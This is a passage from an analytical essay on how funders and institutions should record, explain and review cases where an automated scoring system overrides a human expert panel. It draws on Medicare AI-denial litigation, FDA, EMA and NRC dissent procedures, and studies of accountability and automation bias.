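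Patients normally have to complete Medicare's appeals process before going to court. Snowbeck reports in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* that Judge John Tunheim waived that requirement because the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile. Tunheim dismissed several claims in 2025 but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the court can ask who made them without deciding how much care Lokken needed. Grant applicants seldom have a contract, but if a funder promises that expert reviewers will decide, an applicant could at least cite that promise when challenging an override.

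The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how its nH Predict tool works and whether the tool's designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over records from its internal AI Review Board and documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. It can withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn who really made the decisions, but they can't recalculate the estimate for a particular patient. They got this order more than two years after they sued.

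The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. In September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence and asked both sides to propose new dates (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), so the trial may come later. Any remedy will come too late for Lokken, who has died. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs describe the money they want as either a refund of overpaid premiums or compensation for the broken promises.

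### Who should bring the challenge?

The person affected by an override bears the loss and may know facts that neither the panel nor the system has. But that person sees only their own case. The grant applicant, for example, can't tell whether the formula also leads to refusals for other researchers who took career breaks.

The panel sees many cases and knows which of its points the funder failed to answer. But its members may want to protect their own status, and a court might not let them sue because they have lost nothing themselves. It would be more practical for the funder to let them refer a case for review.

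In the earlier model with five independent reviewers and 10,000 projects, the system rejects about 95 projects that all five reviewers want to fund, and the reviewers are right in 84 of those cases. If applicants appealed as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients, only about ten of those 84 projects would be reconsidered. If the panel could refer cases, all 95 could be reconsidered, and they would make up less than 1 per cent of the funder's caseload. Grant applicants may appeal more or less often than patients, but the panel could refer a case even if the applicant did not know there were grounds for appeal.

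An outside body can find patterns that the people involved in a single case would not notice. The federal review found that insurers refused 40 per cent of requests for skilled nursing care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent of those from everyone else. But the inspectors could only recommend changes, and the agency that runs Medicare did not say whether it agreed.

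Outside reviewers need records. Cobbe and colleagues call a process *reviewable* if its operators keep suitable records at every stage, from commissioning the system to the effects of its decisions. A reviewer can then examine both a single decision and the process that produced it. Cobbe and colleagues object to approaches that leave individuals to understand and challenge the software alone, and warn that incomplete records can mislead. If the funder logs every score but not the choice of inputs, an auditor might blame the officer who sent the letter for a problem that began when somebody left career breaks out of the formula.

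A class action lets individual patients bring evidence of a pattern. UnitedHealth asked the court to look first at the named patients' cases alone and consider whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in them. The court refused because the factual and legal issues were too closely connected to separate.

Lyons and colleagues studied *contestability*, the ability to challenge a decision, through 65 responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics. The respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but they agreed that it should protect individuals and thought it needed the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Most responses came from academics and the private sector, so they provide little evidence of what the people affected would want. An ordinary appeal process would need some changes for overrides, since the person hearing the appeal has to weigh two earlier views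 of the case, the panel's and the system's.

Lyons and colleagues also describe a proposal by Marco Almada to involve a representative group of the people concerned while a system is being designed. If the funder had included someone returning from a career break, that person might have asked, before anyone was refused, why the formula had no input for career breaks.

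## How should a panel's dissent be recorded and shown?

An appeal officer can weigh the panel's view against the system's only if the funder records both. If the funder's database has a single field for the outcome, it shows "declined" both for the applicant whom all five reviewers supported and for one whom all five rejected. The record then omits the panel's dissent from the system, which is the best reason to look at the first case again.

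An average can hide one reviewer's disagreement with the rest of the panel. Suppose one project gets 0.8 from all five reviewers, while another gets 0.9 from four and 0.4 from the fifth. Both average 0.8. In the variant where the panel's mark counts for a fifth of the total, if the system scores both projects 0.59, both finish on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.632 and win a grant. The fifth reviewer may have found a serious flaw in the second project, but someone who sees only the total would not know to ask about it.

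### What a vote leaves out

Recording individual votes is better, but a yes or no can still hide doubt. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on medicines and medical devices. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examined 1,021 votes on cancer drugs. Members explained 97 per cent of their votes, and 92 of the explanations described a difficult decision. One member who was "on the fence" would have preferred a scale, perhaps from 1 to 10. Thirty-five of those 92 votes were in favour, and a simple tally would not distinguish them from votes cast without doubt.

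Doubt is also more common among dissenters. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* found that uncertain members had about seven times the odds of dissenting from the majority or abstaining. Its figures imply that uncertain members cast 76 of the 123 votes against approval and 43 of the 361 votes in favour. If the funder treats every "no" as a firm objection, it will often overstate the disagreement. Reviewers could avoid this by rating their confidence beside each vote.

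Doctors who write treatment guidelines can record their opinions before colleagues influence them. For the *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, which covers a severe lung condition, committee members scored each draft recommendation from 1 to 9, online and anonymously, before they met. Someone with no vote collated the results. The committee revised a draft and voted again if the median score was below 6.5, or if a separate index showed too much disagreement despite an acceptable median.

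The funder could copy most of this, but the guideline committee required reasons only from members who scored a draft below 7. If the grant reviewers had followed that rule, five enthusiastic reviewers would have left no note about the career break, and the funder would have had nothing specific to answer.

### Who may dissent, and who must reply?

The European Commission must explain any departure from the European medicines committee's opinions, which also record disagreements among the committee's members. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), members seek a consensus and otherwise need an absolute majority of everyone entitled to vote. Members who disagree must give their reasons in writing. The committee names them in its opinion and attaches their reasons, which the public can read. Members from Norway and the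 other participating non-EU countries have no vote, but the opinion states their positions too. If someone requests a re-examination of an opinion, the European Medicines Agency's *Guidance document on voting in the framework of discussion and adoption* delays publication of the dissenters' names until that process ends.

The votes matter here because the result alone can mislead. Suppose a committee has 32 voting members, of whom 16 support a medicine, 12 oppose it and four are absent. Under the rules, this is a negative opinion because 16 is not more than half of 32, even though more members supported the medicine than opposed it.

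The article on dissent does not require the majority to reply, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does answer dissenters. An employee or contractor who disagrees with an established position can file a "differing professional opinion", and a separate non-concurrence process covers drafts. The funder can borrow this procedure but can't treat it as a precedent for panels, because the dissenter is typically one specialist who disagrees with the agency.

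The agency's directive, NRC (2023), normally calls for three people to review the objection, including one from a list the dissenter may supply. Before they begin, they write a short statement of the issues and ask the dissenter to agree to it. This makes it harder for the agency to answer a weaker objection than the one it received. With a similar step in grant review, if an official wrote that the reviewers "found the applicant promising", they could reply that they had actually said her career break explained her thin record.

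The three-person panel's report does not bind the senior official who decides, but that official must send the dissenter a decision with reasons detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal, and the official must then respond in writing to the contested points. The NRC keeps the whole file for 30 years. For one dispute over how the agency closed a safety issue, it lists a 12-page panel report from March 2009, a six-page decision from that May and an appeal document from July, so a reader can follow the argument in order.

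This takes time. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency had aimed to finish in 135 business days and did not always succeed. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 days and began ranking objections by safety importance. The 2023 directive had allowed 30 days just for the official's decision after the panel reported. To avoid delays, the staff assigned to an objection will work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, says reviews will be as thorough as before. In two trials of the non-concurrence process, staff took 7.5 business days on average, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of their answers. A short deadline suits the grant case better, since the official has one narrow point to answer and the money may soon be gone.

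### Does recorded dissent change later decisions?

The evidence on this question is limited. In a blog post, NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and 24 decisions on them, but these totals don't show how many dissenters prevailed. *Obstruction of Injustice*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes a case in which a three-person panel agreed with an NRC employee that the agency had wrongly sanctioned the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, though the outcome still depended on the deciding official.

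In an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) compiled more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two dissent processes and checked them against the agency's tracking systems. The data confirmed that the processes were slow but could not confirm or refute the other complaints, such as those about objectivity or the quality of reviews. Although the agency had kept detailed files on individual disputes, it had not tracked the information it needed to judge the process as a whole.

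Harrison's interviewees also broadly agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal reply. A funder that also wants to make better decisions needs to record what changed after each dissent, such as a reversed refusal or a new input to the formula.

Evidence from the FDA's drug centre is slightly encouraging. Harrison cites a 2013 comparison of organisations, which reports that the centre required officials to write a memo when they decided against a recommendation, and that its survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible. But the survey answers measure what staff think of the process, and staff may like a process that has no effect on decisions.

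### One file for each override

The override record for the grant applicant might look like this. The appeal and its result are invented, like the rest of her case.

| Field | Entry | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's votes | Five to fund, none against. Four reviewers certain, one fairly certain | 3 March |
| Panel's reasons | A career break explains the thin track record. Each reviewer's other grounds follow separately | 3 March |
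| System and version | Scoring formula, version 2: 0.5 × track record + 0.3 × novelty + 0.2 × cost fit. Threshold 0.60 | In force since 8 January |
| Inputs and output | 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. Total 0.59, decline | 10 March |
| Contrastive reason | "We reserve this scheme for people with an established record, whatever interrupted it." | 12 March |
| Panel's reply | Four reviewers: answered, but we disagree with the policy. One reviewer: not answered, because the call for applications did not mention this restriction | 19 March |
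| Responsible official | The head of the scheme signed the refusal and had no power to depart from the score. The board had approved the weights | 24 March |
| Result of any challenge | The appeal officer awarded the grant from the reserve, because the call had not announced the restriction | 12 May |
| What changed afterwards | Future calls will state the restriction | 2 June |

The appeal succeeded on a point that only one reviewer raised. If the funder had asked for a joint reply, the other four might have outvoted that reviewer, and the file would then have contained only "answered".

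Each entry should also be dated. The funder's software could withhold the score until all five reviewers have voted, so that none can adjust a vote in response to it. Anyone who finds a mistake should add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place. Recording the version is easy for a formula, but for a language model the funder should keep the exact model version, the instructions, the settings and the full response, because the supplier may replace the model before anyone appeals.

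The head of the scheme could not have acted on the reviewers' objections, and an auditor should ask the board why. Without the entry for the responsible official, the auditor might see only that the head received the objections and refused the grant five days later, and conclude that the head had ignored them.

Some relevant records can be kept outside the individual files. Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. They consider minutes of board meetings about a proposed system worth keeping. Minutes that explain why track record counts for half would be relevant to every applicant, so the funder can store them once and link to them.

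Reviewers could also use the record strategically. A reviewer who dislikes the formula can guess that it will mark down an applicant with few achievements, and may exaggerate their support to compensate. Withholding the score doesn't prevent this. Requiring reviewers to write down a ground that others can check makes it harder, and an auditor might notice a reviewer who praises every application. But the funder shouldn't spend much effort on motives. In its directive, the NRC tells panels to disregard a dissenter's possible motives, which seems right, because whether an applicant took a career break doesn't depend on why the reviewer mentioned it.

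### Who should see the record?

The applicant should see her whole record without the reviewers' names, since she can use their argument about her career break without knowing who made it. An auditor should see every record with the names, including cases where the panel and the system agreed, because nobody can calculate an override rate from the overrides alone. The public needs totals and perhaps a few anonymised examples. Without planned access, people may depend on litigation. The staff's ratings of the humanities grants became public that way, as the exhibits listed by the American Historical Association show.

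Removing names won't always protect reviewers. In a small field, an applicant may recognise a reviewer by an objection they often make, and may later review that reviewer's own application. The funder can reduce the risk by releasing a neutrally worded list of the panel's grounds, provided the reviewers confirm it is accurate. The NRC lets employees file an objection through a manager who keeps their identity confidential. Employees can also ask for their name to be removed from a published file. The agency warns in its directive that confidentiality may still fail, and that anyone can request its records under freedom of information law.

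Reviewers may also keep quiet if they expect to suffer for speaking up. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of NRC employees on their experience with the non-concurrence process. Three-quarters said they received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, and only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and employees with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several claims about performance reviews. An agency spokesman pointed to a division chief who had objected and kept his job.

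A funder can retaliate against outside reviewers who dissent by no longer inviting them. An auditor with access to the reviewers' names could check whether those who often disagree with the formula get fewer invitations than others. A promise not to retaliate would be hard to believe without a check like this.

### Which totals to publish

According to The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky*, the NRC publishes how often its staff dissent, what they dissent about, how the agency resolves the disputes and what staff think of the process, but the State Department does not publish this information about its own dissent channel.

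A count of FDA decisions is a useful model for panels. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers the years 2010 to 2021 and finds that the agency departed from 25 of 207 votes on initial drug approvals, or 12 per cent. It approved 20 of those drugs after the committee had voted against them. It never approved the other five, which the committee had supported, in one case by 12 votes to 8. People made these decisions, but a funder could publish the same figures for software that overrides its panels.

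A single total would not show how united the overridden panels were. In the earlier model with five independent reviewers, each right 70 per cent of the time, and a system right 90 per cent of the time, the breakdown for 10,000 projects is:

| Panel's vote, either way | Projects | Overrides | Share of projects overridden | Share of overrides in which the panel was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,705 | 190 | 11% | 88% |
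| 4–1 | 3,885 | 615 | 16% | 59% |
| 3–2 | 4,410 | 1,499 | 34% | 21% |
| All | 10,000 | about 2,300 | 23% | 36% |

This funder could truthfully announce that its system was right in 64 per cent of overrides. That figure depends on the 3–2 votes, where the panel was nearly undecided, and would hide the fact that when the system overrode a unanimous panel, the panel was right almost nine times out of ten. The funder can fill in every column but the last from its own files. The last requires following up the projects, but even without it, the table identifies the 190 cases most worth examining.

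The funder should count refusals and awards separately, because only refused applicants are likely to complain. It should also publish how many overrides came with a contrastive reason and how many it reversed on appeal. If a category contains only one or two people, the funder can combine several years of figures so that nobody can identify them.

Harrison's interviewees agreed that the number of dissents can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Overrides might similarly fall because the system has improved, or because reviewers have learned to recommend whatever the formula will accept. The meaning of a vote can also depend on how the question was worded. Some FDA committees that voted no were advising the agency to wait for trial results, because of how the agency had framed the question. The funder should therefore publish the question it put to its panels.

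A public register that only lists algorithms and their purposes can't replace such totals. The funder's entry could describe all three inputs and the threshold correctly without showing whether the formula had ever overruled a panel.

### Training a system on split votes

If the funder later trains software on its panels' past decisions, how it recorded their disagreements will affect the software's decisions. Suppose 40 per cent of its reviewers think a career break should excuse a thin record, and a set of otherwise identical applications depends on this question. If the funder drew panels of five at random, those reviewers would have a majority on about 32 per cent of the panels, and those panels would approve the applications they saw. But software that learns only each panel's final decision, and predicts the most common one, would refuse every such application.

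Developers can avoid this by keeping the individual votes. They could train the system to predict the share of reviewers who would support an application, here 40 per cent, so that the official can see that it is contested. Or they could train it to predict each reviewer's vote, so that the official can swap members of the simulated panel and see whether the result changes. If replacing one reviewer turns a refusal into an award, the outcome depends heavily on whom the funder happened to invite.

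The official should not treat five predicted votes as five independent ones, because the same software produces them all and its mistakes can affect more than one. A system that preserves disagreement will preserve one reviewer's prejudice against small universities as readily as another's insight into career breaks, and only the written reasons would help someone tell the two apart. The method also needs many past votes from each reviewer, which a funder won't have if most reviewers serve only once. Those votes must be grouped by reviewer, which makes the reviewers easier to identify.

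Predicted votes also cannot replace a panel that has read the application. The five panel members knew why this applicant's record was thin. If the application data contain no information about career breaks, the software can predict only how reviewers would respond to a thin record without knowing the reason for it.

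## Should reasons be required for every override?

The funder in the invented case wrote a reason for one applicant. In the earlier model with five independent reviewers and a 90 per cent accurate system, the system contradicts the panel's majority in about 2,300 of 10,000 projects. A funder that always followed the system would have to decide whether to write reasons for all, some or none of those cases.

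Writers on automated decisions suggest five main answers. The deploying body could give reasons for every override, or vary them with the stakes and the strength of the panel's agreement. It could test the system in advance instead of explaining individual results. It could allow an override only when a person adopts the reasons as their own, or it could forbid automated overrides altogether. Most of these writers had a single doctor or official in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a panel.

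### Reasons every time

The best case for requiring reasons for every override starts from the person the decision goes against. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes two philosophers who argue this way. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which includes making your own case, working out how to get what you want under a set of rules, and holding people accountable for mistakes. Seth Lazar bases it on democratic legitimacy. Automated systems give some people power over others, and he thinks those people must answer for that power even if the results are the best available.

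Neither argument depends on how the panel voted. An applicant supported by three of five reviewers has the same interest in knowing why she lost as one supported by all five. A rule that requires reasons for every override is also hard to evade. If officials may decide that a case is too minor to explain, they can use that power to avoid explaining awkward cases.

The obvious objection is that writing reasons takes time. If each reason takes an official an hour, the funder would need about 2,300 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. But if each reviewer spends three hours on an application, the panels have already spent 150,000 hours reading, and the reasons add about 1.5 per cent to that. A funder that uses so much expert time can spend an hour explaining why it overrode the result. The objection is stronger where the human assessment was quick, or where people need an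 answer the same day.

Besides taking more hours, requiring reasons for every override would make the reasons less specific. An official with 2,300 letters to write will start reusing sentences, and the applicants with the strongest complaints will get the same stock paragraph as everyone else.

### Reasons that grow with the stakes and the vote

Pasquale would exempt cases that are both simple and low-stakes, such as an online application for a sport fishing licence, provided the applicant can easily appeal to a person. He thinks such cases are fairly rare. But the body deploying the system usually judges the stakes, and it may judge them by its own budget. A large funder may treat a small travel grant as low-stakes even though the grant may decide whether a young researcher can finish a project.

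Varying the duty with the panel's agreement follows from the odds calculation, which makes a united panel hard to dismiss if its members judged independently. The earlier model shows what a funder would gain and lose by limiting the duty to panels that mostly agreed:

| Panels whose overrides need a reason | Overrides to explain, per 10,000 projects | Overrides in which the panel was right | Share of all mistaken overrides |
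|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous only | 190 | 168 | 20% |
| Unanimous, or one dissenter | 805 | 528 | 63% |
| All | 2,305 | 837 | 100% |

Requiring reasons only for overrides of unanimous panels is very efficient, since the panel was right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. But it leaves four-fifths of the mistaken overrides unexplained, because unanimous panels are uncommon. These figures are upper limits, since writing a reason doesn't guarantee that anyone notices the mistake, and the panels would do worse if reviewers tended to make the same errors.

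A better rule would require a reason for every override, and a fuller one when no reviewer has raised an objection that the official can adopt.

### Testing the system instead of explaining it

Some philosophers think explanations matter much less than results. Alex London, whom Buijsman discusses, points out that doctors often use effective treatments without knowing why they work. If hospitals choose a less accurate system because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that people are justified in believing a system's output if a reliable process produced it. Their idea of reliability requires more than a good test score. Software designed to detect criminals from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable, since experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

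Maya Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes without an explanation. This is an advantage of testing over letters, because a thousand letters could each seem plausible even if the system were biased against small universities.

Supporters of testing can also object that a duty to explain overrides protects biased panels. If reviewers undervalue small universities, the funder has to justify each correction, while the reviewers justify nothing. But bias can itself be a good reason for an override. The funder could write, "This panel has scored applicants from small universities lower than others with the same record." It would need evidence for that, and an average doesn't prove that prejudice affected a particular vote. The funder should also require reasons from its reviewers, and if a panel's bias persists, replacing members is better than continuing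 to override it.

Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, a system's accuracy is not enough. People usually make the final decision, and they may ignore the system when it is right or follow it when it is wrong, so the accuracy of the decisions can differ from that of the system. Mistakes are also harder to correct if nobody knows the reasoning. A person can accept every fact in a decision and still dispute the reasoning, and figures on the system's performance don't help with that.

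The first half of his case has little force against the funder's formula, because the formula is binding and officials cannot make it less accurate by misusing it. The second half describes the grant applicant's position exactly. She agrees that her track record is thin and that the sum is correct, but she wants to argue about what a thin record means after a career break, which cannot be settled by test results for 10,000 other applicants.

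Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. So the disagreement is partly about evidence, which the funder can't easily collect because it rarely learns how the projects it declined would have gone.

### Does somebody have to have reasoned?

If a language model writes a careful, relevant paragraph about the career break and the funder sends it, Pasquale would say that the funder has still not given a reason, because no person did the reasoning.

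He rejects the reply that the model is like a law clerk who drafts a memo for a judge, because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk knows, while a language model only predicts the next piece of text. He also thinks the comparison is irrelevant where the law requires the decision-maker to engage personally with people's arguments. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about the software that explains opaque models. Explaining a decision by someone's reasons requires assuming that they have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and opaque models don't meet that condition. The article recommends treating the software's output as a causal explanation, and warns that calling it a reason may lead people to rely on it too much.

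*Justifiability and AI* (2026) defends the opposite view, that we can trust a model whose decisions are justifiable even if nobody can explain them. It borrows a distinction from the philosophy of action between *motivating reasons*, the considerations that moved somebody to act, and *normative reasons*, the considerations that count in favour of the act regardless of who noticed them. Explaining a decision requires motivating reasons, but justifying it requires only normative ones.

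If another grant already pays for the same work, that counts against funding the project, whether a reviewer or a program discovered it. But a funder can nearly always find a fact that supports its decision afterwards, such as a shortage of money. The applicant can hold the funder to a reason only if someone with authority adopted it when making the decision.

Pasquale's claim about predicting text is the weaker part of his argument, because people disagree about what language models do and the models keep changing. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim, since even a system that reasoned very well could not answer to a court for the funder's decision.

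Pasquale acknowledges that human adoption takes time. In an Australian immigration case with more than 700 pages of submissions, he thinks the minister had to read only the core arguments that might decide the case. If there are too many cases even for that, he says, the government should appoint more ministers or let more people decide. By this standard, the funder's official must read the note about the career break but can skip most of the budget tables.

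A more serious objection is that the human may make a bad system look safe. Green argues that rules on human oversight do this, and that they also shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to junior staff who have little power over it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has similar worries. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says staff may hesitate to overrule a system for fear that it will turn out to be right. It also points out that the exams regulator behind England's A-level algorithm had an external advisory group that could not change the algorithm.

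The reply is to require that the result be adopted by someone who is free to refuse it. For the funder, that again means treating the formula's result as a draft. This still wouldn't answer Green's deeper complaint that an agency should change or stop using an algorithm that leaves out something the decision must take into account. He is surely right about repeated cases. Once reviewers have mentioned a career break in twenty files, the funder should add career breaks to the formula instead of writing another letter.

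### Keeping the system out of the refusal

Buijsman would allow opaque systems but keep their output at a distance from the final decision, and he gives three examples. At one health insurer, software pays claims that score above a threshold, and an employee assesses the rest without automated advice. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and patients were sent for more tests if either flagged a concern. A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and useful tests, but clinicians make the diagnosis.

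In the screening trial, the software could overrule a radiologist who saw nothing wrong, but only to send the patient for another examination. A funder could handle disagreements between its system and its review panel the same way. The system would flag what it found, such as an overlapping grant, and the reviewers would decide whether it mattered, so any refusal would come from people who could explain it.

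The insurance example is harder for a funder with a fixed budget to follow, because an insurer can pay an extra claim without taking money from another customer's claim. If the funder's system could approve projects that the panel had rejected, each approval would displace a project that the panel preferred, and the override would harm that project's applicant.

Banning overrides also means losing whatever the system does better than the panel. In the model, always following the panel's majority leads to 1,631 mistakes in 10,000 projects, 631 more than the 1,000 from always following the system. A mixed rule, in which the funder follows the panel when at most one member dissents and the system when the vote is 3–2, leads to about 750.

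That objection depends on the assumption that the system is right 90 per cent of the time. If its accuracy falls below about 84 per cent, the majority of this panel is more accurate than the system, so the ban does not reduce accuracy. The language models that researchers have tested on grant applications were well below that level of accuracy.

### Does having to give reasons improve decisions?

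Supporters of required reasons hope that writing them makes officials think. Psychologists have studied this question for decades in research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify yourself to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed that research and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) draws on their review in discussing how to improve American intelligence work. It calls accountability "no panacea" and says that anyone who proposes it as a cure should first run carefully controlled field trials.

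Philip Tetlock, one of the reviewers, was blunter in an interview with Government Executive (2017). He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps, he said, only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

An earlier experiment, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), tested a theory of why these conditions matter. According to the theory, people who know what their audience thinks, and have not committed themselves, agree with it because that is easiest. People who don't know what the audience thinks consider more sides of the question. Those who have already committed themselves look for arguments to support what they did.

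Officials who explain an override usually know that the funder adopted the formula and presumably wants to defend it, and the formula has already refused the applicant. The theory predicts that they will agree with management or look for excuses. To get the benefit of requiring reasons, the funder would have to tell officials about this duty before they open the file, keep the refusal provisional, and send the reasons to someone whose opinion they can't guess.

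*Do the Right Thing* found that accountability sometimes led advertising staff to stress information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. The staff came from several agencies and took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement.

The most direct test of writing reasons is Liu's *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), which reports three experiments with serving judges in China. The first exposed judges to a stimulus intended to make them dislike a defendant. Those who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than those who decided straight away. In the second, simply making judges wait and deliberate had a similar effect. In the third, judges delegated the writing, as they might to a law clerk, and this reinforced their biases.

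The second result suggests that writing may help mainly because it slows people down. A compulsory pause would take less work, but it would give the applicant nothing to challenge. The third result is a reason for caution about software that drafts reasons, such as Nevada's system for benefit appeals, because a referee who lets a program write the ruling skips the step that seemed to help. Liu studied delegation to clerks, not software, so the effect may differ.

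Written reasons can also disguise bias. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that Chinese judges influenced by improper factors used a range of legal techniques to rationalise the result. Writing reasons first may weaken a prejudice, but a skilled writer may still be able to hide what remains.

Another possible side effect is stricter rule-following. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, observe that people expect written reasons to make judges follow legal norms more strictly, and that earlier experiments had looked at bias, not at judges' willingness to depart from a formal rule. Strictness is welcome when the rule is sound, but it could harm the grant applicant, since "the score was below 0.60" is much easier to write than a defence of an exception.

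Requiring reasons may work best when results are also checked. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who were accountable for both their methods and their results were more accurate than those accountable for their methods alone, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for their results. This suggests that a funder can both test its system and explain its decisions.

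All of these studies tested people, and none shows that requiring reasons improves a system's decisions. The causes of the effect in people may not exist in software. A fixed formula returns the same result whether or not an explanation is required. A language model might give a better answer if it writes out its reasoning first, but that would need separate tests, since a model has no career or reputation to protect.

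### People who can see the computer's answer

A human who must adopt the reasons for an override has to judge when the system is wrong. Experiments on this are discouraging, because people both accept wrong decisions from the system and reject correct ones.

Buijsman reports a study in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews and could change their answers after seeing those of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people with no help. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

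Another study found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters assessing 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience.

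Training is not a reliable remedy. When business consultants used GPT-4, now an old model, on problems where it lacked important context, they did 23 per cent worse than colleagues without it. According to Buijsman, those who had a short training session did worse than those who had not.

Explanations can lead people to trust an automated system when they shouldn't. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, including one where the explanations were unrelated to how the system worked. Kazim and Tomlinson describe a study in which people lost confidence in an automated aid after seeing it make mistakes. Telling them why it might make mistakes restored their confidence, even when that confidence was unwarranted.

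Buijsman reads the evidence more hopefully. He accepts that the usual kinds of explanation, such as lists of important factors, make little or no difference. But in a few studies, including one from 2025, researchers designed explanations that made an answer easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers. In another experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and gave others explanations too. When the chatbot became less accurate, those who had seen only answers kept relying on it as before.

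A reason seems to be useful when the reader can check it quickly. An official told "This overlaps with a grant awarded last year" can look up the grant, but "Novelty contributed 0.09" is useful only to an official who already understands the formula. Officials also need time to check, and Kazim and Tomlinson report that people are more likely to defer to a system when they have several tasks at once or when checking its output is complicated.

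These studies concern the person who uses the system. They don't tell us whether a good explanation helps the applicant who receives the refusal.

### What umpires did when a machine could overrule them

A panel may behave differently once it knows that a system can override it. The best evidence comes from tennis. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system, then shows on a screen where the ball landed, so the crowd can see whether the officials were wrong. The officials don't know what Hawk-Eye has recorded when they make their calls.

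*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in all of them, so the researchers could check calls that nobody challenged. Before challenges were allowed, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25 per cent of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, while wrong "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside the line were 4.1 points less common.

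The likely explanation is that officials moved towards the mistake that was less trouble to correct. When an official wrongly calls a ball in, the correction usually settles the point, but a wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. Within matches, officials also became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye had reversed an "out" call.

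Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials became careless because a machine would catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, but this difference could be due to chance. An earlier version of the research, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, claimed that officials made fewer mistakes overall. The evidence for a change in the kind of mistake is stronger, although review was not randomly assigned to tournaments. Among events observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

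Players' challenges also corrected about a third of the wrong "in" calls within 100 mm of the line. If they corrected the same share of wrong "in" calls on the closest balls, about 22 per cent of balls landing just outside would still have counted as in, slightly fewer than before.

Nobody in these matches had to give reasons, so the study tests the effect of being overruled, not of a duty to explain. Line calls also have one correct answer, and the official has no private knowledge that would make Hawk-Eye's answer wrong, whereas the grant reviewers had information that the formula did not include.

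Still, the study suggests one way a fall in overrides could mislead a funder. If the funder publishes only cases where the system overruled a recommendation to fund, reviewers can avoid embarrassment by recommending fewer doubtful projects. The funder should therefore record how often its panels recommend funding before and after it introduces the system.

### The five positions compared

A funder can combine several of these positions, for example by testing its system every year and requiring a named official to adopt a short reason for each override. The figures in the table come from the model with independent reviewers.

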